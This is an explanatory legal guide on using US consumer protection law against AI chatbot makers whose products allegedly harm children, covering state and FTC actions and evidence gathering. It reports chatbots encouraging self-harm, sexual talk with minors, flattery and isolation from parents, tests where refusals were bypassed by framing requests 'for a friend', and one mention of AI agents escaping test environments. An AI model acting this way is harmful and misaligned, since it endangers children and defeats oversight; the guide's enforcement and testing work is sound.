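# Using US Consumer Protection Law to Protect Children from AI Products

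## The products, the harms and the laws that apply

US consumer protection statutes ban unfair or deceptive business conduct without naming particular products. Officials have long used them against false advertising, hidden fees and careless handling of personal data. Since January 2026, state attorneys general have also used them against companies whose AI products, they allege, harm children. That month, Kentucky brought the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). By mid-November, at least ten other states had sued a chatbot company over harm to young people.

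Legislatures have started to write rules specifically for chatbots. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills. But bills take time to become law, and an official who wants to act against a product children already use can often rely only on the general statutes.

### The products

A general chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions and helps with tasks in ordinary conversation. OpenAI sets a minimum age of 13 and requires a parent's permission for users under 18. OpenAI told the Associated Press that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users come for learning, information, skill-building or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

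A companion chatbot simulates a friend, partner or confidant in continuing conversation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that laws passed by California and New York in 2025 define these chatbots partly by their ability to sustain a human-like relationship by asking for personal details and recalling them later. Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies, comes up most often in the early cases. Its users talk to "characters", which include celebrity personas and children's cartoon figures, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

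The two types overlap because a teenager can use a homework tool as a confidant. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, addressed this by asking about use rather than product type. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to report on how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teens, including the chatbots' safety "when acting as companions". The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, most of which make general products. The agency worried that chatbots mimic human emotions and intentions and usually talk like a friend, which may lead children in particular to trust them.

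A talking toy is a plush animal, doll or small robot with a chatbot inside. It has a microphone and speaker instead of a screen and keyboard, so a child too young to read can use it. The buyer is nearly always an adult, who has little information about the toy beyond the box and the advertising.

Image generators make a picture from a typed description or alter a photograph that someone uploads. Some apps do little except turn pictures of clothed people into fake nudes. The child who is harmed may never have used the product, because a classmate can upload a school photograph of them.

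### The harms

Most public accounts of harm come from court complaints and officials' press releases, which give one side's allegations. Settlements tend to leave these allegations untested because they end cases without a trial. Google and Character.AI, for example, settled several suits in January 2026.

The most serious allegation is that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached him in planning and taking his own life (Ortutay, *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*, 2025). Other families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or hurt themselves after using it (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

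Sexual conversation often appears in the same complaints. A Florida mother who sued Character.AI for wrongful death in 2024 described her son's relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive. Kentucky also alleges that the app exposed children to sexual conduct.

Emotional dependence is harder to establish. Tech Policy Press' *FTC Opens Inquiry into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* reports that Adam Raine's parents say their son developed a harmful psychological dependence on ChatGPT, and that some experts call such systems "emotionally deceptive" by design because they create the illusion of a real relationship. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teens from confiding in parents, authorities or friends. OpenAI replies that teens spend on average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but a small group of very heavy users could be in serious trouble without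 raising that average much.

The Illinois Attorney General noted that Character.AI has hosted chatbot characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. The company told the Associated Press in 2025 that its chats all carry a prominent disclaimer, which tells users that the characters aren't real people and that their words are fiction. It is unclear whether a distressed 14-year-old would take the disclaimer more seriously than the character, and a court may have to decide.

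Data collection can harm users even when the conversation goes well. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and Character.AI holds private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, those records became an asset that a buyer might acquire.

Among AI products, image generators are the main source of sexual images of real children. Criminal law deals with the person who makes or shares such an image, while consumer protection law deals with any wrongdoing by the company that supplied the tool.

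Ortutay wrote that research has shown chatbots giving children dangerous advice about drugs, alcohol and eating disorders. A saved transcript can prove what a chatbot wrote to a particular child, but proving that the words caused an injury is much harder, especially if the child was already unwell. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns against "moral panic" and wants safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools, an approach that still leaves enforcers plenty to investigate.

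### How consumer protection law works

Legislators cannot list every dishonest or harmful practice in advance, so they ban them in general terms and leave agencies and courts to apply the ban to new cases. The FTC has used its general ban to police companies' data privacy and cybersecurity practices, which the ban does not mention (Congressional Research Service, *Unfair or Deceptive Acts or Practices (UDAP) Enforcement Authority*, 2022). Applying the ban to chatbots extends it in the same way. Because the wording is so broad, nobody can be sure how it applies to a new product until a court has ruled.

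The FTC enforces the ban nationally, and attorneys general enforce it in their states. They don't have to show that the company broke a contract with anyone. They look instead at how the company treated consumers in general, including what it advertised, how it designed the product and what it did with the data. This matters for children because a 13-year-old on a free app has paid nothing, and the company's terms of service may promise very little.

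A family's injury suit differs from a case brought by a state attorney general. Parents who sue for wrongful death have to prove that the product caused their child's death, and they receive the damages if they win. An attorney general sues on behalf of the state and can ask for court orders, civil penalties (sums that the company pays to the government) and restitution for consumers, but does not represent any individual consumer, as the National Association of Attorneys General's *Consumer Protection 101* points out. For example, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards for ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). Orders like these could make the product safer for every child in the state, while the parents of an injured child receive nothing from the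 case.

One kind of case can lead to the other. Several states, Illinois among them, began investigating Character.AI after the Florida mother sued.

Families can make only limited use of consumer protection statutes themselves. Private litigants cannot enforce the FTC Act, according to *Statutory Authority and Laws Enforced*. State statutes let consumers sue, but Carter (2018) found in *Consumer Protection in the States* that 21 states do not let people sue over intangible injuries, such as an invasion of privacy. Much of the harm a chatbot might do to a child could be intangible.

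### The three main sources of law

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" (FTC, 2025). It covers most US businesses, with a few exceptions such as banks. The FTC often relies on it when no narrower statute applies.

Every state and the District of Columbia has a similar statute, known as a UDAP law (for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"), which its attorney general can enforce, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* (2025). Legislatures passed many of these laws during the wave of consumer activism that began in the mid-1960s, and they modelled one large group, the "Little FTC Acts", on Section 5 (*Overview of State Consumer Protection Laws*). All the state laws ban deception, and many also ban unfair conduct.

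The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) is a federal law that governs the online collection of personal data from children under 13. It covers only data, so a chatbot's harmful advice to a 12-year-old does not in itself break it. TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay $400 million to resolve federal claims that it had illegally collected such data, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*.

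### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- 2024: A Florida mother files a wrongful death suit against Character.AI.
- Summer 2025: The National Association of Attorneys General writes to technology companies, promising to protect children from "predatory artificial intelligence products".
- Summer 2025: Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI.
- 11 September 2025: The FTC announces its orders to seven chatbot companies.
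- December 2025: A group of 42 attorneys general urges more than a dozen companies to curb chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions.
- 8 January 2026: Kentucky sues Character Technologies.
- January 2026: Google and Character.AI settle several private suits.
- August 2026: Meta agrees to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, a social media case that Levy treats as the forerunner of the chatbot suits.
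- 28 September 2026: Florida asks a court to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, as reported in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.
- 30 September 2026: News breaks of a broader FTC investigation, not specific to children, in CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026).
- 12 October 2026: Character Technologies announces in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it has filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and will seek a buyer.
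- 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sue OpenAI in separate cases.
- 14 October 2026: A coalition of 40 attorneys general asks for protections for children and consumers in any sale of Character.AI.
- Mid-October 2026: The FTC sends compulsory demands to two of the companies in its broader investigation, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
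- 17 November 2026: Oregon sues OpenAI for $2.035 billion, as announced by Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*.

In early December 2026, the eight October suits were only seven weeks old, and Oregon's was less than three weeks old. The states' claims are allegations, and OpenAI says it has already built protections for children into ChatGPT.

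### An invented case

The real cases are new and their facts are disputed, so an invented case helps show how the law applies. The company and the app are fictional, and the numbers are assumed to be proven.

- The product is a companion app with an age rating of 12+.
- The company advertises it as "safe for teens".
- The app has no age check.
- In one state it has 60,000 users under 18, and 5,000 of them are under 13.
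- The company's own filters have flagged 200 chats for self-harm.

The age rating and the advertisement do not quite match. A 12+ rating includes 12-year-olds, who are not yet teens and whose data COPPA covers. No child is known to have been harmed. The 200 flagged chats might be cries for help, song lyrics or repeated messages from a few users, and the count alone does not show how the chatbot replied. On these facts, no family could bring a wrongful death suit. The state's attorney general might still have a case, because the advertisement, the missing age check and the handling of the flagged chats are things the company did, or failed to do, toward 60,000 children.

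## Choosing an enforcer and opening an investigation

The attorney general of the state where the hypothetical app has its 60,000 young users could act alone, join with other attorneys general, or leave the matter to the FTC. The choice affects which laws apply, how much information the company must hand over before anyone sues, and who can drop the case.

### Whom each can reach

The FTC can act on a product's effects anywhere in the country, and one order can change the product for every American user. A state attorney general can act only on conduct that affects the state and may have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over a company based elsewhere.

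A state seldom has difficulty establishing jurisdiction over the out-of-state maker of a popular chatbot. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*. It filed on 1 June 2026 against five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, none of them based in Florida. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) bases jurisdiction on ChatGPT's millions of users in the state. It names Altman personally because he allegedly chooses which features go into the product.

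One of the five defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit. The FTC Act mostly doesn't cover genuine nonprofits, whereas Florida's statute expressly covers nonprofit activity. When a company has a nonprofit parent, as OpenAI does, a state may therefore be able to sue the parent even if the FTC would have trouble doing so.

Neither enforcer has to wait for an injured family to complain. To bring a case, the FTC needs reason to believe that a company is breaking the law and that the case would serve the public interest, and its commissioners have to vote to proceed. Florida's attorney general also had to decide that suing served the public interest, but didn't need anyone else's vote.

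News reports and private lawsuits often prompt enforcers to act. Holyoak, then an FTC commissioner, wrote in 2025 that she had pushed for a study of companion chatbots after reports of "alarming interactions" with young users. Other reports suggested that employees had warned their companies about releasing the chatbots without enough protection for young people.

The FTC's response to such reports depends on its priorities. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), the agency's head of consumer protection, put protecting children online at the top of its privacy work. He also called for an approach to AI that would not burden innovation, and gave two cases as illustrations.

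The FTC accused a company called Workado of advertising an AI-text detector as about 98% accurate when its own tests had found 53% accuracy on non-academic writing. In another case, the FTC settled in 2024 with Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, but set the order aside in December 2025, reasoning that a company does not break the law merely because someone might misuse its product. A case against a chatbot company that makes a false safety claim would look more like Workado's. It would be harder to persuade the present FTC to act against a company whose chatbot is dangerous but that has made no false claim, although Rytr's case differs in that its tool did not talk to children.

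### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress meant the FTC to be somewhat independent of the White House. No more than three of its five commissioners may belong to the same party, and the law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office".

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of the two Democratic commissioners, without giving any of those reasons. She was told only that her service was "inconsistent with" the administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Trump also fired the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. Both sued, but Bedoya later resigned and the court dismissed his claims, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Slaughter won in the lower court.

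The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The majority overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected commissioners from being fired without cause (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). A president can now remove a commissioner over a policy disagreement, which could include one about whether to sue an AI company.

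The commission is also short of members. Holyoak, a Republican, left in November 2025, and by April 2026 only Chairman Andrew Ferguson and Mark Meador remained (Lima-Strong 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*). Two commissioners can make valid decisions, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *And then there were two*, but either can block a case by voting no. In November Trump nominated Mufarrige to an open seat, and the Senate scheduled his hearing for 1 December 2026. If confirmed, he would be the third Republican on a commission with no Democrats (Godoy 2026, *Trump’s latest FTC commissioner pick faces senate hearing*).

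The FTC openly aligns itself with the White House. It told senators in its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that it had often served as "the tip of the spear" for the administration's consumer and innovation priorities. In Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission*, lawyers at the firm Wiley expect enforcement to shift more with each change of administration. As the Rytr reversal shows, a later commission can set aside an existing order against a company, and it could do the same to a settlement that protects children.

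The White House can set the FTC's position on state law too. A presidential order required the agency to explain how Section 5 might override state laws that force AI companies to alter "truthful outputs", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The FTC then argued, in a proposed statement, that federal law "impliedly" displaces such laws where they conflict with a federal scheme. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) notes that the agency acknowledged the FTC Act has no provision expressly displacing them.

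A chatbot company might cite the statement against a state. That would be a weak defense to a claim that the company lied to parents, because a ban on lying in advertisements does not require a chatbot to change a truthful answer.

State attorneys general have their own political interests, and most have to win elections. But the president can't remove them, and attorneys general from both parties have acted against chatbot companies. In June 2026, Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI, and New York's Democratic attorney general subpoenaed the company 11 days later.

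### Study orders and investigative demands

The FTC has two main ways of making a company answer questions before a lawsuit, and news reports sometimes blur them.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to report information for a study. A company must comply with a 6(b) order, but the FTC does not have to suspect it of anything to issue one. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* describes these studies as broad and "not tied to a specific law-enforcement case".

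An agency issues a civil investigative demand as part of an investigation of possible lawbreaking. The demand can require internal documents and sworn testimony as well as written answers, so it is much better suited to finding out what a company's managers knew. A recipient can challenge it in court, which takes time. For example, groups that promote gender-related medical care for minors were still fighting FTC demands in court in April 2026.

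The September 2025 orders on chatbots and children were 6(b) orders. The commissioners approved them 3–0. The FTC asked the seven companies how they:

- make money from user engagement
- process what users type and generate replies
- develop and approve chatbot characters
- test for harm before and after release
- reduce harm, particularly to children
- tell users and parents about risks, intended ages and data collection
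- enforce their own rules, including age limits
- use or share personal information from conversations

The answers to these questions could help someone build a case. A company that makes money from long conversations has a reason to keep a lonely child talking, and its test results may show whether it knew the risks. But a state cannot count on using the answers, because the companies send them to the FTC, which has to protect confidential business information and may publish only general findings. The list of companies questioned also leaves out toy makers and the makers of many small companion apps.

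The study is slow, even though the FTC chose only a few companies to finish it sooner. In June 2026, when data was already arriving, Ferguson told MLex (2026) that such studies usually take about five years and that he hoped to publish this one "sometime next year", meaning 2027. As of early December 2026, the FTC had published no report from the study and announced no case arising from it.

Ferguson wants to understand the market before suing anyone, saying "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He has a reasonable argument, since whether a safety claim misleads people depends partly on what they expect from a chatbot, and the companies' answers may help the FTC find out. But some claims need less research. If a company advertises an age check that does not exist, investigators can prove that without studying the whole industry. Ferguson also said he respected Florida's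 decision to sue.

In October 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays the account of Axios's unnamed source, who said that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked about security incidents and safeguards. The source also said that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify.

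These demands came out of the broader investigation that the FTC had opened over the summer. According to CBS News, both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Those incidents have little to do with a teenager confiding in a chatbot, but the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, some of which could be relevant to claims about children. If they are, the FTC can widen its questions.

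### How states investigate together

State attorneys general can also demand documents before suing, and they often work together when a company operates nationwide. They began their efforts on chatbots by writing letters.

Attorneys general issued a warning through their national association in August 2025, and 42 of them sent a letter in December, but neither required any company to produce documents. Such letters do make it harder for a recipient to claim later that nobody warned it of the danger, and they show which states might join an investigation. In January 2026, a group of attorneys general sent a separate letter to xAI about sexual images.

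On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a coalition of 42 states' attorneys general, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition*. The ABA Journal reported that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation.

The subpoena covers much more than children. It asks about advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, consumer and health data, and activities relating to minors and older people, according to the Miami Herald's *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. It also seeks internal company policies and information about the AI models. Tom's Hardware reports that it also covers "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy could matter more for a distressed child than any single forbidden topic, because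 a chatbot that agrees with everything may agree that life is not worth living.

OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, from The Innovation Attorney, explains that in a multistate investigation one attorney general coordinates the work and serves a single subpoena, and the participating states share the evidence. This spares the company dozens of overlapping demands, but it helps small states more than the company, since few of them could afford to review a large AI company's internal records alone.

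The drawback is that dozens of offices with different statutes and politics have to agree on what to do next. A state that wants to move faster can act alone, as Florida did. States can also investigate jointly but sue separately, and the nine states that sued OpenAI in October and November filed separate cases.

### Free chatbots and children who pay nothing

An enforcer also has to check that the statute covers the product. Many state laws apply only to "trade or commerce", and a company might argue that giving away a chatbot is neither.

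The FTC can usually act against a free product without serious difficulty. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", and the agency has used it against social networks that charge their users nothing. State laws vary more in their wording. Florida's statute defines trade or commerce to include "providing" or "distributing" a service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and "or otherwise" could easily cover a free app.

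Florida's complaint also alleges facts that would help under a narrower definition. It describes free ChatGPT as a limited version of a product that OpenAI sells by subscription, which makes the free version look like a sample. It says that users who pay nothing still provide something valuable, because OpenAI uses their conversations by default to improve the chatbot. And it estimates that OpenAI earns millions of dollars a year from offering its products in Florida. An investigator in another state could likewise look for a paid version, commercial use of the data and revenue from local users.

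However, an attorney general might struggle to show that a chatbot is commerce if a volunteer posted it online as a free companion, with no advertisements or subscriptions, and made no use of the conversations.

A case may also depend on whether a child who pays nothing is a "consumer". Some statutes limit some protections to people who buy or lease something, although these limits affect private lawsuits more often than an attorney general's. Florida avoids this problem by defining "consumer" to include a child acting through a parent or guardian.

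In other cases, the parent may be the better consumer to build the case around. Parents buy the toy, pay for the subscription or give permission for the account, and the company often aims its safety claims at them. Florida alleges that OpenAI targeted families with assurances that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. A parent who relied on such an assurance could have been misled even if the child never saw it.

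State statutes also differ in the conduct they ban. Where the law bans only deception, an attorney general needs to show a misleading statement or omission. A company that truthfully advertised "an unfiltered chatbot for ages 12 and up" might escape liability under such a law, however harmful the chatbot's conversations were. A ban on unfair practices could still apply to that company.

Other statutes list the practices they prohibit. Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act names many specific practices, and its general clause on other unfair or deceptive conduct covers only conduct that the attorney general has already addressed by rule. Legislators wrote most of these lists before chatbots existed in their present form. An investigator in such a state should match the facts to a listed practice before sending any demand, because a false claim about a product's qualities will usually fit one,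 but emotional manipulation may not.

### Why Florida stayed out of federal court

Florida filed its case in state court in Highlands County. In paragraph 30 of the complaint, it said it was suing "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida" and disclaimed any federal claim that might be read into the complaint.

Paragraph 30 is meant to keep the case in state court. A company sued there can sometimes move the case to federal court, usually because the claim arises under federal law or because the two sides are citizens of different states. The second ground normally fails when a state is the only plaintiff, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The paragraph is intended to rule out the first.

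The paragraph also addresses the risk that citing federal statutes elsewhere in the complaint could put the case in federal court. Federal courts occasionally accept a state-law case if it turns on an important federal question. If Florida had argued that ChatGPT was unfair because it broke COPPA, OpenAI could have replied that the whole claim depended on a federal statute. Florida therefore says that it cites federal law only to "underscore public policy" and to inform its state claims.

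Despite the disclaimer, OpenAI can still use federal law in its defence, including Section 230, which shields online services from liability for other people's content. A federal defence does not ordinarily move a case to federal court, so a state judge would rule on that defence.

An attorney general may prefer state court because its judges regularly apply the state's consumer protection statute, and the state's highest court has the final say on what the statute means. Keeping the case there also avoids the risk that federal judges will combine it with families' injury suits from around the country, which could delay the state's case while the parties dispute what caused each child's injuries.

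But a state that sues in its own courts gives up its COPPA claims, because COPPA lets attorneys general enforce it only in federal court. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state, yet under paragraph 30 it can use that allegation only to support its state claims. A state with strong evidence of illegal data collection and a weak statute of its own might sensibly choose federal court.

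Florida also stated that the violations affected more than one of the state's judicial circuits, because a local prosecutor can be the proper enforcer when a violation stays within one circuit.

### Who should pursue the invented app

The state's attorney general should take the lead.

The FTC could require changes to the app for users in every state, and it already treats false claims about AI products and children's data as priorities. But it is still studying chatbots, and it may deal with OpenAI and Anthropic before it gets to one small app. Even if the FTC won, consumers might get little money, because its power to recover money for breaches of Section 5 is limited.

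The attorney general can act without anyone else's vote, and 60,000 affected children live in the state. The "safe for teens" advertisement gives the state a possible deception claim even if its statute does not ban unfair conduct. If the app is free, investigators should find out early whether the company sells a premium version or profits from the conversations.

The attorney general should send a civil investigative demand before filing a lawsuit, because nobody outside the company yet knows how the chatbot replied in the 200 flagged chats. If it directed every child to a crisis line, a claim that it encouraged self-harm would fail, although a claim about the missing age check might survive. Calling other attorneys general would also be worthwhile, since the company probably has users in their states and the states could share the work.

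The attorney general could add a COPPA claim on behalf of the 5,000 children under 13, but only by going to federal court. It would be better to keep the advertising case in state court and refer the data collection to the FTC, which has brought many COPPA cases. If the FTC showed no interest, the state could still bring a separate COPPA suit.

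## Gathering evidence of exposure, harm and knowledge

To win a case against a chatbot company, a state generally needs evidence that children used the product, that the product gave harmful replies, and that injury followed or was likely. The state does not always need to prove that the company knew of the danger, because a false safety claim can break the law even if the company believed it. But some states allow civil penalties only for willful violations. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Oregon calls OpenAI's violations "willful".

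Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that the state's suit arose from incidents across the country, not from a specific incident in Oregon. When his office announced the suit, it relied on "multiple studies" of what ChatGPT tells children, as Duncan wrote. A state that sues without pointing to a local victim needs studies that can withstand cross-examination.

### Children's use and ages

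Surveys give a rough idea of exposure. Two-thirds of 9- to 17-year-olds have used AI chatbots, and 40% mentioned ChatGPT, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families.

A national survey can't show how many children use a product in one state. The Florida Attorney General alleges tens of thousands of users under 13, but only "upon information and belief", which means the state thinks the number is right but may not yet be able to prove it. The state makes all its allegations on this basis except those about the defendants' public statements. OpenAI's account records could confirm or refute the number.

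The simplest record of a user's age is the birth date entered at sign-up, but children lie about their ages. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that testers easily got around the age limits on companion apps. Parental permission is no more reliable if nobody confirms it, and Oregon alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm it.

A company may also estimate its users' ages. OpenAI does this with a model that considers an account's age, hours of activity, topics of conversation and other signs. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that OpenAI automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI should therefore be able to count the accounts it has classified as belonging to minors. A state could demand the count for its own residents, which would be evidence of children's exposure and of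 what the company knew about their ages.

The estimates can miss children. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that the institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT referred to that age in a reply, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teen version.

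It is debatable whether a company "knows" a child's age when the child has told only the chatbot. The answer matters most under COPPA, which in some cases requires "actual knowledge". For other claims, a state can argue that the company had the information and chose not to use it.

### Tests with accounts posing as children

Investigators can't responsibly ask a depressed child to find out how a chatbot talks about suicide. Instead, adults pose as children.

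The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT using accounts opened for three invented 13-year-olds. One had suicidal thoughts, another was fixated on losing weight, and the third was curious about alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each and talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o model for up to two hours per account. ChatGPT gave advice about self-harm within two minutes, produced a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and drafted suicide notes within 72 minutes. When it refused a request, the researchers could easily get an answer by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation.

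The center's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a separate test using OpenAI's API, an interface that lets programmers query a model directly. Researchers sent the same 60 prompts 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 responses harmful. These requests did not come from the teen accounts, so the figure does not show how ChatGPT responded to users registered as 13. The app did worse than the API, giving a harmful answer to 45 of the 60 prompts, while the API gave at least one harmful answer to 36.

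Sending each prompt to the API 20 times is still useful, because OpenAI would struggle to dismiss a regular failure as a fluke. Twenty-four of the 60 prompts never produced a harmful answer, but the other 36 produced one in 638 of 720 attempts, or about 89% of the time.

It could more easily attack the prompts and the scoring. The center wrote its prompts to probe for failures, so the results don't show how often an ordinary teenager gets harmful answers. Some questions were fairly mild, such as what "legal highs" are and whether skin-picking delays healing. The center's own researchers also decided which answers counted as harmful.

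The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the chats and found that ChatGPT typically warned against risky activity before giving detailed plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. A warning doesn't make a plan for self-injury safe, but if a state leaves the warnings out of its complaint, the defence will probably raise them.

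Researchers ran a longer test on Character.AI for ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025). They played five children aged 12 to 15 and told each chatbot the child's age within the first five minutes. They chose 50 characters, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions. In about 50 hours of conversation they logged 669 harmful responses:

- 296 involving grooming or sexual exploitation
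- 173 involving emotional manipulation and addiction
- 98 involving violence or harm to the child or others
- 58 involving mental health risks
- 44 involving racism or hate speech

One character told a supposed 13-year-old how to hide from her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants.

The group's average of one harmful interaction every five minutes is a poor guide to a typical child's experience. After 15 minutes with each character, the researchers dropped 24 that were repetitive or showed little initiative and spent the remaining time with the other 26. The researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves. They also counted every harmful response separately, so one long sexual scene could add many to the total.

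ParentsTogether Action published the full transcripts, so an enforcer could use the worst conversations rather than the average. The transcripts show what the app allowed when both the account and the conversation identified the user as a child.

### Old answers from a changed product

Both tests date from 2025, and companies revise their chatbots often. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians compared a new version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the newer model gave 52% fewer undesired answers.

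Transcripts from GPT-4o can prove what OpenAI offered children in the summer of 2025. That may be enough if a state wants penalties for that period. But the transcripts are weak evidence of what ChatGPT would tell a child now, which a judge will want to know before ordering changes to the product.

The institute tested a more recent version. It ran prompts on teen accounts in July and early August 2026, just before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, and reran them on the same kinds of accounts afterwards. In all, it tested more than 4,000 prompts.

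ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teens to talk to a trusted adult. But when clinical reviewers thought a prompt called for a crisis resource, it named a hotline less often, in 23% of responses after the launch compared with 33% before, according to Fowler. The Youth AI Safety Institute's own summary gives a milder figure, with ChatGPT missing more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. The two figures presumably count different kinds of referral, which a state should check before putting either in a complaint.

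The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Parents did receive four alerts for other accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting, also includes Common Sense Media's response that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no timely alert.

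OpenAI's logs could settle the dispute, because they should record when each account was linked and when each message arrived. Even if OpenAI is right, a delay of several hours could matter to a parent who links an account because a child seems to be in danger that night.

Defence lawyers will also ask who ran the tests. The center and ParentsTogether Action campaign for tighter rules. The institute takes money from industry, including makers of some products it rates, although it says it keeps full editorial independence. The pediatrician Jenny Radesky helped ParentsTogether Action sort its findings and sits on the institute's board of advisors, so the two projects are not completely separate.

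For these reasons a state should run its own tests. Its investigators should:

- open accounts at several ages, with adult accounts for comparison
- record the date, settings, model and every message
- wait until parental alerts are active
- run each prompt many times, with and without coaxing
- have outside clinicians score the answers without knowing which account received them
- repeat the tests shortly before filing and again before trial

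Clinicians won't always agree on whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable. When OpenAI had experts judge its models' answers this way, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A state would therefore do best to build its case on answers that nearly every clinician would condemn.

### Company records

Test accounts show what a chatbot can do. Company records can show what it did with real children, and who knew.

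In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of all users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By September 2026 it claimed more than a billion weekly users, and at the same rate at least 1.5 million of them would show such signs each week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the two groups may overlap.

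OpenAI did not say how many of these users were minors, and it warned that the estimates might change materially. Such estimates are difficult to make because even a good filter raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk, and a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and about 5,000 who are not, so only about a fifth of the flags would be correct.

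The estimates show that by October 2025 OpenAI knew that many people in danger were confiding in ChatGPT, and that the company had some ability to detect them. They do not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal.

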